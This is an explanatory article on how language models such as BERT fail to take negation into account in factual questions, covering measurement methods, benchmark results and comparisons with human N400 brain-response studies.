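# Insensitivity of language models to negation in factual questions

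## What it means to ignore negation, and how it is measured

Insensitivity to negation is the tendency of a language model to give the same answer to a factual question and to its negation. For example, a model may answer "Madrid" both to "What is the capital of Spain?" and to "What is not the capital of Spain?" Researchers described this tendency in 2019 in BERT, a model Google had released the year before, which completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". Far larger models still show it. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues put negated questions to eight models, which repeated their original answer in 37 to 71% of the cases where that answer had been correct.

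The prompts "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of" are a negated pair because they differ only in a negation word. Anyone who knows what a beagle is will complete the affirmative prompt with "dog". The same knowledge rules out "dog" for the negated prompt, where "cat", "bird" or "fruit" would all be correct. "Hound" would be wrong, because a beagle is also a hound. The negated prompt requires no further fact about beagles, only a different use of the same one. Nora Kassner, who ran some of the early tests on BERT, said in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbots Don’t Know What Stuff Isn’t* that a model that has a fact should "automatically also know" that the negated statement is false.

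### Judging, choosing and completing

A test can ask a model whether a whole statement is true. If the model calls "A beagle is a type of dog" true, it must call "A beagle is not a type of dog" false. The two verdicts must be opposite even if the model has the fact wrong, so a tester needs no answer key to catch a model that gives both statements the same verdict. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, gives the example of Meta's LLaMa-2 70b, which answered "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?".

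For a model that gives probabilities, the probabilities of a statement and its negation must sum to 1. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) measured how far models depart from this. They used 160 texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. For each label, they asked both "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", which gave 480 pairs of questions. They avoided the shorter "Is the label not X?" because English speakers can take it as a leading question, with "yes" as the expected reply. The albatross question has this form, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

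Even with the careful wording, the probabilities that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B gave to "yes" for a statement and its negation had a sum that differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and the model rejected both in 196 of the 480 pairs. Those figures are based on the probability that the first word of the reply was "yes". When Li and colleagues had the model write its probabilities as numbers instead, the average difference fell to 0.122. The probability a model gives a statement therefore depends on how it is asked, and each result applies to only one way of asking.

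The choice of formula also matters. Li and colleagues count any deviation from 1 in the sum of the values a model gives to a statement and its negation. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) counts only the excess above 1, so a model that gives 0.2 to a statement and 0.3 to its negation commits no violation. This suits the paper's task, which is judging whether a conclusion follows from given premises, because sometimes neither the conclusion nor its negation follows. But with plain facts, such as whether a beagle is a dog, either the statement or its negation must be true, and the formula would excuse a model that rejects both. The paper notes that a low sum is enough to avoid a violation.

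Multiple-choice tests instead require the model to change its answer when the prompt is negated. With the options "dog" and "cat", the right choice for the affirmative prompt is the wrong one for the negated prompt. A model that guesses will get about half of the negated questions right, while a model that knows all the facts but ignores "not" will get none right. A score far below half therefore suggests that the model knows the facts but ignores negation. A score near half is harder to interpret, since the model could be guessing or taking account of "not" only some of the time.

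In open completion the model has no options to choose from, and the negation excludes only the original answer, so many others remain valid. For Yoon and colleagues' question about Spain, Madrid is wrong, but Paris or any other city is acceptable. They do not regard this as a flaw, and their instructions to the model that screened the questions include the line "Do not confuse multiple valid answers with ambiguity." But having so many valid answers limits what a grader can check. Yoon and colleagues check that the original answer is absent and that the new one is the right kind of thing, such as the name of a city, but they deliberately do not check whether the new answer is true.

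### Models, logits and probabilities

Most of the early tests used cloze questions, in which the model fills in a word missing from a sentence. BERT is a masked model, trained largely to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. GPT and most of today's chatbots are autoregressive models, which learn to predict the next word from the words before it. A blank in the middle of a sentence therefore suits only masked models. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) puts the missing word last, so that all the relevant context comes before it and the test works for both kinds of model.

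She also placed a full stop after the blank, to make BERT more likely to supply a single word rather than the start of a longer phrase. Such details can greatly change a result. On another of Ettinger's tests, of everyday inferences, Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Life after BERT*, found that BERT's accuracy was 3% without the full stop and 52.9% with it.

Both kinds of model compute a raw score, the logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in their vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e, about 2.718, to the power of each logit and dividing the result by the total for all tokens. This keeps the tokens in the same order. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two probabilities, so a token whose logit is 2 points higher is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

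A base model has been trained only to predict text. Post-training on example dialogues and on people's preferences between replies turns it into an assistant. A repeated answer can mean different things in the two kinds of model. A base model that continues "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog" may be partway through a sensible sentence, such as "A beagle is not a type of dog that likes to be left alone", because an autoregressive model sees no full stop after the blank. This explanation doesn't apply to an assistant that replies "dog" to a direct negated question. Researchers who want to know what text prediction alone teaches still have reason to prefer base models. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, chose them to exclude the influence of each developer's post-training data.

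### Three measures that share a name

The answer-change rate is the share of negated pairs on which the model's top answer differs between the two prompts. *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky, 2023) compares the most probable word for each prompt and counts every pair. Yoon and colleagues count only pairs on which the model answered the original question correctly, and they use another model to judge whether the two answers mean the same. Their restriction is reasonable because a model that wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia would be right to give the same answer when asked what is not the capital.

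The true-completion preference is the share of prompts on which the model gives a true completion more probability than a false one. Ettinger computes it separately for affirmative and negated prompts. On her simple sentences about things like robins and hammers, both sizes of BERT scored 100% on the affirmative prompts and 0% on the negated ones.

The logit shift rate is the share of negated pairs in which adding the negation moves the scores towards the correct answer to the negated prompt, whether or not the top answer changes. Zhou and colleagues choose one correct answer for each prompt in a pair, for example "frog" for "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is" and "dog" for "An animal that is not an amphibian is". For each prompt, they subtract the logit of "frog" from the logit of "dog". The pair counts as a success if this difference is higher for the negated prompt than for the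 affirmative one.

Three of these papers use "sensitivity" for different measures. Ettinger uses it for the true-completion preference, Shivagunde and colleagues for the answer-change rate, and Zhou and colleagues for the logit shift rate. Their sensitivity results are therefore not directly comparable.

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose a model assigns the following logits to two words and lower logits to every other word.

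| Prompt | Logit of "dog" | Logit of "cat" | "cat" minus "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beagle is a type of | 12 | 5 | −7 |
| A beagle is not a type of | 9 | 7 | −2 |

After the affirmative prompt, "dog" is e⁷, or about 1,100, times as probable as "cat". After the negated prompt, it is only about 7.4 times as probable. The word "not" has shifted the scores strongly in the right direction, raising the logit of "cat" minus that of "dog" from −7 to −2, so the pair counts as a success for the logit shift rate. But "dog" is still the top answer, so the pair fails on the answer-change rate. It also fails on the true-completion preference for the negated prompt, where "cat" would make a true sentence and "dog" a false one. If the logit of "dog" had dropped to 6 instead of 9, the pair would have passed on all three measures.

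Zhou and colleagues tested six base models and found logit shift rates between 95.1 and 97.8%. The models' accuracy, the paper's term for how often they prefer the true completion, was between 91.8 and 96.5% on affirmative prompts but only between 45.2 and 57.6% on negated ones. The researchers also replaced the chosen answers with random words 500 times for each model, and the average shift with the real answers was larger than chance could plausibly explain. Negation therefore changes the models' scores but often doesn't change the answer, which is all that a user sees.

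The measures can also disagree in the other direction. One version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, had a true-completion preference of 27.8% on Ettinger's negated prompts, compared with 0% for BERT. But Lialin and colleagues found that its predictions changed in only 5.5% of cases when the prompts were negated. The model completed both "An ant is a" and "An ant is not a" with "vegetable", so its mistake about ants happened to make the negated sentence true.

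A changed answer can be just as misleading. The larger BERT completed "A robin is a" with "bird" and "A robin is not a" with "robin", so its answer changed, but to an absurd one. According to figures from Shivagunde and colleagues, this model changed its answer on 33.3% of Ettinger's 18 simple pairs. It preferred the true completion on 0% of the negated prompts. Both measures are needed to describe how the model handles "not".

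### Honesty and belief

*Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on standards for what AI systems assert, distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. A truthful system avoids stating falsehoods, and an honest system asserts only what it believes. The paper is about conversational systems and excludes BERT as too simple. An assistant that affirms both "A beagle is a type of dog" and "A beagle is not a type of dog" has asserted a falsehood. The same is true when nobody knows the answer. A system that affirms both that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is not has said something false. Li and colleagues point out a practical problem for automated systems that act on a model's verdicts, which is that the action depends on whether someone happened to phrase the question positively or negatively.

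Honesty is harder to assess, because it presupposes that the system has beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) make coherence one condition for attributing beliefs to a model. Its degrees of belief should roughly obey the laws of probability, and rewording a statement without changing its meaning should not change them. They do not require perfect coherence, which people do not achieve either. By this standard, a single answer to a single wording is weak evidence of belief. "Dog" may reflect a stored fact about beagles, or it may be the word that most often appears near "beagle". If the model also says "dog" after "not", there is some reason to suspect the latter. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, therefore treats answers as beliefs only if they stay consistent across related questions. Larger models pass its consistency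 checks more often.

Another, milder explanation for a repeated answer is that the model has learned the fact reliably but mishandles the word "not". In that case, its answer to the affirmative question is sound and only its answer to the negated question is misleading. The answers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

One objection to expecting coherence from language models is that they learn from text that contradicts itself, so a model that captured the text faithfully would have contradictory beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes this problem and argues that it has a solution. The objection seems weak for simple facts, because few writers dispute that beagles are dogs. It is also stronger for a base model, whose task is to reproduce text, than for an assistant, whose user gets a false answer wherever the contradiction came from.

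A coherent model can still be wrong. If it called every true statement false and every false one true, it would give opposite verdicts on each negated pair and be wrong every time. Herrmann and Levinstein make a related point about internal states, that one which tracked what most Westerners believe could also be coherent without being the model's own belief. Tests of negation are therefore most informative when they start from facts the model gets right in the affirmative.

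## Human sentence verification and the tests it gave BERT, 1983 to 2023

The simple sentences on which BERT scored 100% without "not" and 0% with it come from a 1983 psychology experiment. By then, psychologists were already using short statements such as "A sparrow is not a vehicle" to study how people understand negation. In these sentence-verification tasks, participants read a statement and press a button to mark it true or false. They usually take longer to judge negated statements than affirmative ones. They also take longer to reject "A sparrow is a vehicle" than to accept "A sparrow is a bird". But with negated statements, they take longer to accept "A sparrow is not a vehicle" than to reject "A sparrow is not a bird".

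A common explanation was that people process a negated statement in two steps. Staab, Urbach and Kutas (2008), in *Negation Processing in Context Is Not (Always) Delayed*, describe how this would work in a 1972 experiment by Clark and Chase, whose participants compared sentences with a picture of a star above a plus sign. Readers of "The plus isn't above the star" would start with a provisional verdict of "true", change it to "false" because the inner statement, "The plus is above the star", does not match the picture, and then change it back to "true" because of the negation. "The star isn't above the plus" would require only one change, so people could reject it sooner.

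Response times measure only the total time a person takes to verify a sentence. For *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification* (1983), Fischler, Bloom and colleagues recorded participants' brain activity to see what happens during that time.

### The N400

The N400 is a brief negative voltage that electrodes on the scalp pick up about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Every content word in a sentence produces one, and it is larger when the word fits its context poorly. Kutas and Hillyard discovered it in 1980 with sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks". A last word that made sense but appeared in larger type did not enlarge the N400, so it seems to depend on meaning rather than surprise in general.

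According to Haase, Spychalska and Werning (2019), in *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge*, the N400 shrinks as a word's cloze probability, the share of people who choose that word to complete the sentence, rises. It grows with the word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it. In base 2, a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. Language models produce such probabilities, and researchers have used them to predict the N400.

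Fischler and colleagues showed participants each sentence in parts, such as "A sparrow", then "is not", then "a vehicle". The participants judged whether the sentence was true. *Dogs Cannot Bark*, a later study of brain responses to negated statements, reports that they had less than a second to answer. The design combined affirmative and negated sentences with related and unrelated nouns, as in these examples from Staab and colleagues.

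| Sentence | True? | Nouns related? | N400 to the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robin is a bird | Yes | Yes | Smaller |
| A robin is a vehicle | No | No | Larger |
| A robin is not a bird | No | Yes | Smaller |
| A robin is not a vehicle | Yes | No | Larger |

The N400 depended on whether the nouns were related, and adding "not" did not change this. The effect appeared between about 250 and 450 milliseconds after the last part of the sentence. Response times did depend on the negation, so people had processed it by the time they pressed the button. Fischler and colleagues concluded that the N400 reflected a mismatch between the two nouns at an early stage, and that people deal with a negation only after they have understood what it negates.

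Staab and colleagues offer another interpretation. People normally use negation to deny something that somebody might suppose. In a 1965 experiment by Wason, participants found it easier to produce "Circle number 4 is not red" when most of the other circles were red. Nobody supposes that a robin is a vehicle, so even a reader who takes "not" into account immediately has no reason to expect "vehicle" next. The negation also leaves so many possible endings that no single word is especially predictable. On this view, Fischler's sentences could not have revealed an early effect of negation even if there was one.

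### Negated sentences that someone would say

Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, tested whether the problem lay in the sentences. They wrote 320 sets of four sentences, each with an affirmative and a negated version for each of two opposite words, such as "safe" and "dangerous". Thirty students rated each sentence from 1 to 5 on how true it was and on how natural it would be to say in conversation. The researchers kept the 120 sets whose true negated sentences were rated most natural and the 120 whose true negated sentences were rated least natural.

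"With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous" belongs to the natural group because people might well think that scuba-diving is dangerous. "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous" belongs to the unnatural group. The students rated the true negated sentences in both groups as true, with averages of 4.52 for the natural group and 4.77 for the unnatural group, but their average naturalness ratings were 3.90 and 1.93, respectively.

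Twenty-eight students then read the sentences silently, one word at a time, and 24 of them produced recordings clean enough to use. Their only task besides reading was to indicate occasionally whether a word in green was related to the sentence before it. They did not have to judge whether the sentences were true.

In the natural sentences, false words produced a larger N400 than true words, by practically the same amount with and without negation. Readers had therefore used the "not" in "isn't" in less than half a second. In the unnatural sentences, false words produced a larger N400 when there was no negation, but true and false words produced similar responses after a negation.

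This result is strong evidence against the idea that people always process negation late, but it does not fully explain Fischler's finding. Fischler's negated sentences produced a reversed effect, while these unnatural ones produced none. Nieuwland and Kuperberg suggest that word association may account for part of the difference. "Robin" is much closer to "bird" than to "tree", whereas "safe" and "dangerous" are both related to bulletproof vests. They also note that the experiments differed in several other ways, and they do not rule out that people sometimes process negation in two stages.

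Haase and colleagues tried to reduce the role of association while keeping the sentences isolated. They used German statements about well-known people, like "George Clooney is not a singer", in which the true and false words were both professions from similar fields. In affirmative sentences, the false profession produced a larger N400. In negated sentences, the true profession tended to produce the larger response, as in Fischler's experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant. Using more closely related words was therefore not enough to make the N400 depend on whether the sentence was true. Extra time to process the negation does not seem to be enough either. Haase and colleagues describe an experiment by Dudschig and colleagues that moved the negation to the start, as in "It is not true that zebras are stripy", and the N400 still did not depend on the negation.

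A suitable context can help readers take negation into account. Staab and colleagues wrote short stories to test this. In one, a passenger called Joe wants something salty and can choose between pretzels and cookies, and the last sentence says which snack he bought or didn't buy. In these stories, negation could change which word readers expected, as measured by the N400. Two further experiments measured how long people took to verify the last sentence, and suggested that negation has this effect only if readers have enough time and mental capacity.

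### The same sentences as a test of BERT

For *What BERT is not*, Ettinger looked for human experiments in which the N400, a brain response, did not match the answers people give when they have time to think. She expected the sentences from these experiments to be hard for a model that did not use all the information in its prompt. She says explicitly that she was not testing whether BERT processes language as people do.

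She built her simple sentences from Fischler's 18 subject nouns and nine category nouns, replacing "bass" with "salmon" because "bass" is ambiguous. Each subject appears in an affirmative and a negated sentence, each with a right and a wrong category, which gives 18 × 2 × 2 = 72 items. She added 16 contexts from Nieuwland and Kuperberg, including the natural "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy" and the less natural "Rockets and missiles aren't very slow". With two versions and two completions each, these make another 64 items, so the published paper calls the whole set NEG-136. The 2019 preprint counts the 16 contexts as single items and calls it NEG-88, but the results are the same.

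BERT clearly had the facts it needed for the simple sentences, since the correct category was always among its five most probable words in the affirmative versions. The correct category ranked first in 38.9% of cases for the smaller model, BERT-base, and in 44.4% for BERT-large. In all other cases, the top-ranked word repeated the subject, as in "A daisy is a daisy", which is true but uninformative.

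BERT did respond to some short words. For "A hammer is a", BERT-large's top five words were "hammer", "tool", "weapon", "nail" and "device". Changing the final "a" to "an" replaced all five, and the new top three were "object", "instrument" and "axe". Adding "not" before "an" left those three in the same order.

The results on the supplementary sentences were different. The table gives the true-completion preference, in per cent, for each kind of sentence.

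| Sentences | Model | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | BERT-base | 100 | 0 |
| Simple | BERT-large | 100 | 0 |
| Natural | BERT-base | 62.5 | 87.5 |
| Natural | BERT-large | 75 | 100 |
| Less natural | BERT-base | 75 | 0 |
| Less natural | BERT-large | 75 | 0 |

A model that ignored "not" would prefer the same word in both sentences of a negated pair, so it would be right about exactly one of them. Its two percentages would add up to 100, as BERT's do on the simple sentences. On the natural sentences they add up to 150 for BERT-base and 175 for BERT-large. BERT-large was right about both sentences in three quarters of the natural pairs, which it could not have done by ignoring the negation. On the less natural sentences the total is 75. In a quarter of those pairs, BERT's preference changed in the wrong direction, so it preferred the false word in both sentences.

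These percentages are based on very few sentences. They are all multiples of 12.5, which fits eight contexts of each kind, so 87.5% means seven out of eight. BERT-large's individual predictions are also less impressive than its score. Its two most probable words after "Most smokers find that quitting is very" were "difficult" and "easy". It also ranked "romantic" among its top five words for describing a fast food dinner on a first date, whether or not the sentence was negated.

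Other models did not share BERT's success on the natural sentences. Lialin and colleagues gave Ettinger's test to 20 further models, including versions of RoBERTa, ALBERT, T5 and GPT-2. On the natural sentences, each model's affirmative and negated percentages add up to between 50 and 137.5, and most of the totals are no more than 100. Natural sentences alone therefore do not solve the problem for language models in general.

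On the simple sentences, only BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate it, scored 0% with negation. But when each model's affirmative and negated scores are added together, the totals for the 20 models lie between about 83 and 111, roughly where they would be if the models ignored "not" or guessed. Lialin and colleagues single out RoBERTa-large as sensitive to negation because its predictions changed in 33% of cases. It preferred the true completion for 66.7% of the affirmative sentences and 33.3% of the negated ones, which add up to exactly 100, so changing its answers did not make it more accurate overall.

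In the preprint of *What BERT is not*, Ettinger considers BERT's results more likely to come from statements like the natural ones being more common in its training text than from naturalness itself, although she gives no counts. She argues that a model trained to predict words will rely on whatever cues predict them best, and "not" often gives little indication of what comes next.

### Larger sets of sentences

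Shivagunde and colleagues objected that 18 pairs of simple sentences are too few to support firm conclusions. They calculated that the test's statistical power, the probability of detecting a difference that really exists, was 0.01. They then built two larger sets. For the first, they filled Fischler's sentence pattern with nouns from a 1969 list of categories and their members, which gave 770 pairs. For the second, they had GPT-3 write 12,000 sentences based on a few examples. They discarded 87.5% of these, mostly duplicates, which left 750 pairs.

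Shivagunde and colleagues tested 22 models, and most changed their answers more often on the new pairs than on the original ones. BERT-base changed its answer on 16.7% of the original pairs, 53.5% of the 770 template pairs and 35.9% of the 750 GPT-3 pairs. They concluded that the small size of the original test might have skewed the earlier findings.

The power of 0.01 is less damaging to Ettinger's result than it sounds, because it is the power to tell the two best models apart by their accuracy on the affirmative sentences. Several models scored 100% on those sentences, so there was hardly any difference to detect. The template set, which produced the 53.5%, has a power of only 0.04 by the same calculation. Neither figure measures the probability that BERT scored 0% on the negated sentences by chance.

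If BERT preferred the true completion half the time, the chance that it would never do so in 18 cases would be 1 in 2¹⁸, or 1 in 262,144. If it did so 15% of the time, the chance would be 0.85¹⁸, or about 1 in 19. These calculations treat the cases as independent, but they are not quite independent because they involve only nine categories. Eighteen cases are too few to show that the true rate is exactly zero, but enough to show that it is low for sentences of this kind.

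Shivagunde and colleagues also did not repeat Ettinger's measurement on the larger sets. They report how often the top answer changed, but not how often the new answer was true. GPT-3 changed its answer on every pair in both sets, but this does not show how many of its negated sentences were correct. The answer-change rate could rise even if a model still preferred the true completion in 0% of negated sentences.

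Some of the rise may not be due to the meaning of "not". The correct category was among BERT-base's top five words for all the original affirmative sentences, but for only 58.4% of the template sentences and 55.3% of the GPT-3 ones. When no word is clearly the most probable, almost any addition to the prompt could change the top prediction. The paper does not include a comparison with an added word that leaves the answer unchanged, such as "really", which would have helped to separate this effect from that of negation. The lower accuracy does not necessarily mean that BERT lacked the facts, since people often chose other words too. Two annotators who completed a sample of the affirmative sentences gave the intended word in 58.5% of the template cases and 45.5% of the GPT-3 cases.

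Some of the figures are also doubtful. For the original 18 pairs, Shivagunde and colleagues give an answer-change rate of 55.6% for one version of ALBERT and 50% for RoBERTa-large, but Lialin and colleagues, whom they cite as the source, give 5.5% and 33%. On the new pairs, T5-large has a rate of 44% on the template set and exactly 0% on the GPT-3 set, which looks more like a fault in the testing than a property of the model. The new sets are good evidence that "not" affects BERT's top answer more often than the original pairs suggested, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

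### How far the comparison with the N400 goes

On Fischler's sentences, BERT's probabilities and the human N400 both indicate that "bird" fits better than "tree" or "vehicle" after "A robin is not a". This is not very surprising, because both measure how well a word fits the words before it, and "robin" and "bird" are closely associated. The similarity supports the view that association strongly influences both, but it does not show that BERT and the brain produce their responses by similar processes.

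BERT's likeness to human readers is also incomplete. In Nieuwland and Kuperberg's unnatural negated sentences, readers' N400s were similar whether a word made the sentence true or false. BERT gave the false word a higher probability in every one of these sentences that Ettinger used.

The most important difference is that people show other brain responses besides the N400. Wiswede, Koranyi and colleagues (2013), in *Validating the truth of propositions*, had participants read true and false sentences, half of them negated. One group judged whether some of the sentences were true, while the other only compared sentences with each other. In both groups, the N400 was larger when the subject and object did not match. In the group that judged truth, false sentences also produced a later negative voltage, between 500 and 1,000 milliseconds after the last word. Haase and colleagues report that this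 later response began at about 500 milliseconds for affirmative sentences but only at about 800 for negated ones.

This later response depended on whether the sentence was false, and it took longer to appear when the sentence contained a negation. Wiswede and colleagues found no such response in the other group and concluded that people do not check truth automatically. Haase and colleagues caution that this conclusion relies on the absence of an effect. Mismatches between words, by contrast, can influence people who are not judging truth. In *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks*, participants only had to say whether a sentence had mentioned the objects in a picture, but they still responded faster after false negated sentences than after true ones.

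Ettinger's test uses the probabilities BERT assigns to the missing word, and BERT has no later step in which it could reject "A robin is not a bird". Fischler's participants could have the same early response and still take account of "not" when they pressed the button. The comparison with the N400 therefore makes BERT's preference for "bird" easier to understand, but it does not show that BERT handles negation as people do.

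Ettinger's simple sentences may not be a fair test of BERT. Nieuwland and Kuperberg note that after "Bulletproof vests aren't very", people would expect a word like "comfortable" or "cheap", which makes the sentence both true and informative. Ettinger's sentences instead compare a false completion with one that is true but pointless, and training to predict text gives a model little basis for assigning either a high probability. For "A robin is not a", BERT-large did rank a better completion, "penguin", third, after "robin" and "bird".

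## Negated fill-in-the-blank facts, 2019 to 2025

Ettinger's simple sentences covered 18 subjects and nine categories. The same year, Kassner and Schütze tested BERT and other models on 42,867 negated sentences about people, places, companies and everyday things (*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, 2019). Their results include "Birds cannot fly" and "A beagle is not a type of dog".

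### From LAMA to negated LAMA

They started from LAMA (short for "language model analysis"), a set of fill-in-the-blank questions that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues built in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) to measure how many facts a model can recall. Knowledge bases store facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). For most relations, Petroni and colleagues wrote a template such as "[subject] was born in [object]", then filled in the subject and left the object blank. A model answers correctly if it ranks the recorded object first. Every object is a single token, and all models chose from the same list of about 21,000 tokens.

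The facts come from four sources. Google-RE has places and dates of birth and places of death. T-REx has 41 relations from Wikidata, a public knowledge base. ConceptNet has common-sense facts. SQuAD supplied 305 questions, which the researchers reworded so that "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by". Within T-REx, a relation is one-to-one if each subject has its own object, such as a country and its capital. It is many-to-one if many subjects share an object, such as people who died in Paris, and many-to-many if subjects can also have several objects, such as countries with diplomatic relations.

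Kassner and Schütze inserted a negation into each template by hand, so a single edit to "X was born in Y" negated 2,937 questions. ConceptNet's sentences have no common template, so they used only the 2,996 of 11,458 that were easy to negate automatically, mainly very short sentences and those with phrases such as "is a type of". About 92% of the 42,867 sentences in total come from 44 templates, so the set is less varied than its size suggests, and one awkward template can affect thousands of results.

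### Overlap and rank correlation

The first of their two measures, overlap, is the percentage of negated pairs for which the model's top answer is the same with and without the negation. It equals 100% minus the answer-change rate and includes every pair, whether or not the original answer was correct.

The second is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of all the candidate words before and after the negation. If n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks, then

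ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The correlation is 1 if the order stays the same, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if the order reverses. The table gives the correlation and then the overlap, both in per cent, for three of the five models. Transformer-XL is autoregressive, while ELMo combines a network that reads forwards with one that reads backwards.

| Facts | Transformer-XL | ELMo 5.5B | BERT-large |
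|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 92.8 / 47.1 | 96.0 / 22.9 | 88.3 / 20.1 |
| Date of birth | 87.8 / 21.9 | 90.7 / 7.5 | 56.8 / 0.3 |
| Place of death | 85.8 / 1.4 | 95.9 / 80.7 | 87.0 / 13.2 |
| T-REx, one-to-one | 89.7 / 88.7 | 93.0 / 56.5 | 47.2 / 22.7 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 90.6 / 46.6 | 96.3 / 89.4 | 84.8 / 45.0 |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 92.4 / 44.2 | 96.2 / 80.5 | 88.9 / 54.2 |
| ConceptNet | 91.1 / 32.0 | 96.2 / 53.5 | 88.6 / 31.3 |
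| SQuAD | 91.8 / 46.9 | 96.4 / 53.1 | 86.5 / 41.9 |

The many-to-one relations are the largest group, with 20,006 facts. On these, BERT-large had a correlation of 84.8% and gave the same top answer to both prompts in 45.0% of pairs. The corresponding figures were 87.4% and 52.1% for BERT-base, and 96.2% and 78.6% for an older version of ELMo. Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models hardly distinguish affirmative from negated sentences, and that BERT does slightly better than the others.

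A reviewer suspected that rank correlations might be high whatever the change to the prompt. To check, the researchers paired each question BERT-large had answered correctly, such as one about Einstein's birth, with a question that used the same template but had a different subject and answer, such as one about Newton's. These pairs usually had significantly lower correlations than the negated pairs, so changing the subject altered the ranking more than adding "not" did. The two exceptions were the one-to-one relations and dates of birth, where BERT-large's correlations for negated pairs were also lowest.

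This control shows that the correlation can fall, but not that it should fall when a model handles "not" correctly. Suppose a model responded to the negation in "A beagle is not a type of" by moving the false word from first to last among 21,000 candidates and keeping the others in order. That response would be perfect, yet the correlation would still be 0.9997. The correlation also gives little information about the top answer. Transformer-XL had similar correlations for places of death and one-to-one relations, but its overlaps were 1.4% and 88.7%. Overlap is therefore more useful for judging a model's answers.

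### Birds, beagles and Lexus

This table shows some of the individual predictions behind these averages. It gives BERT-large's three most probable words for three negated pairs, with the natural logarithms of their probabilities.

| Prompt | Top three words |
|---|---|
| Birds can | fly (−0.5), sing (−2.3), talk (−2.8) |
| Birds cannot | fly (−0.3), sing (−3.6), speak (−4.1) |
| A beagle is a type of | dog (−0.1), animal (−3.7), pigeon (−4.1) |
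| A beagle is not a type of | dog (−0.2), horse (−3.8), animal (−4.1) |
| Lexus is owned by | Toyota (−1.4), Renault (−2.0), Nissan (−2.4) |
| Lexus is not owned by | Ferrari (−1.0), Fiat (−1.4), BMW (−3.7) |

A log-probability of −0.5 is a probability of e^−0.5, or about 61%. For birds, the negation raised the probability of "fly" from 61% to 74%. For the beagle, it lowered the probability of "dog" only from 90% to 82%, and the runner-up, "horse", had about 2%. In a more extreme row, BERT-large gave "Plato" a probability of 22% after "Platonism is named after" and 79% after "Platonism is not named after".

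The model handled the Lexus pair well. It gave "Toyota" a probability of 25% in the affirmative prompt and at most 2.5% in the negated one, where all of the top three words make the sentence true. Renault and Nissan also dropped out of the top three in the negated prompt, although they would have been correct there too, and Italian carmakers ranked highest.

BERT also responded sensibly to "The capital of X is not". Its top predictions were words like "listed", "known" and "mentioned" rather than cities. Kassner and Schütze consider these predictions appropriate because people write such sentences more often than "The capital of X is not Paris". This helps to explain the low figures for one-to-one relations. The overlap for dates of birth was even lower, at 0.3%, but this does not show that the models handled negation well. Text rarely mentions when someone was not born, and the models' predictions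 for these prompts were often nonsense.

### How many repeated answers were false

Overlap includes pairs in which the original answer was wrong, and a wrong answer usually becomes right when the model repeats it after "not". Petroni and colleagues found that ELMo 5.5B answered only 6.5% of the original many-to-one questions correctly. Since it repeated its answer in 89.4% of pairs, it must have repeated a wrong answer in at least 82.9%. Its high overlap therefore mostly reflects how little its answers changed, and only occasionally a denial of a fact it had just recalled. BERT-large answered 34.2% of these questions correctly and repeated its answer in 45.0% of pairs, so it repeated a wrong answer in at least 10.8%.

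Later studies used a stricter measure, the share of negated questions for which the model's top answer is the one recorded as correct for the original question. Rezaei and Blanco (2025) report this share for models not trained with their own method in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*. On T-REx, BERT-large gave the recorded answer to 30.02% of the original questions and 24.88% of the negated ones, a drop of only about a sixth, although the negation made that answer false. For RoBERTa-large, the figures were 15.48% and 14.32%. On SQuAD, BERT-large gave the recorded answer to 48 of the original questions and 48 of the negated ones.

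*Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues, 2021) reports similar figures for BERT-base on T-REx, with 29.10% for the original questions and 21.42% for the negated ones. The two studies disagree on SQuAD, where Hosseini and colleagues give BERT-base an error rate of 8.61% on the negated questions and Rezaei and Blanco give 13.16%. Small differences on this set of about 300 questions therefore deserve little weight.

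Negation had more effect on Google-RE, where it reduced the rate at which BERT-large gave the recorded answer from 9.78% to 2.04%. However, this source includes the dates of birth, and for "was not born in" BERT sometimes named a country instead of a city. Rezaei and Blanco caution that a model can reach an error rate near zero by answering at random whenever a prompt contains a negation. A low error rate is therefore weak evidence that a model understands negation, though a high one does suggest that it fails to.

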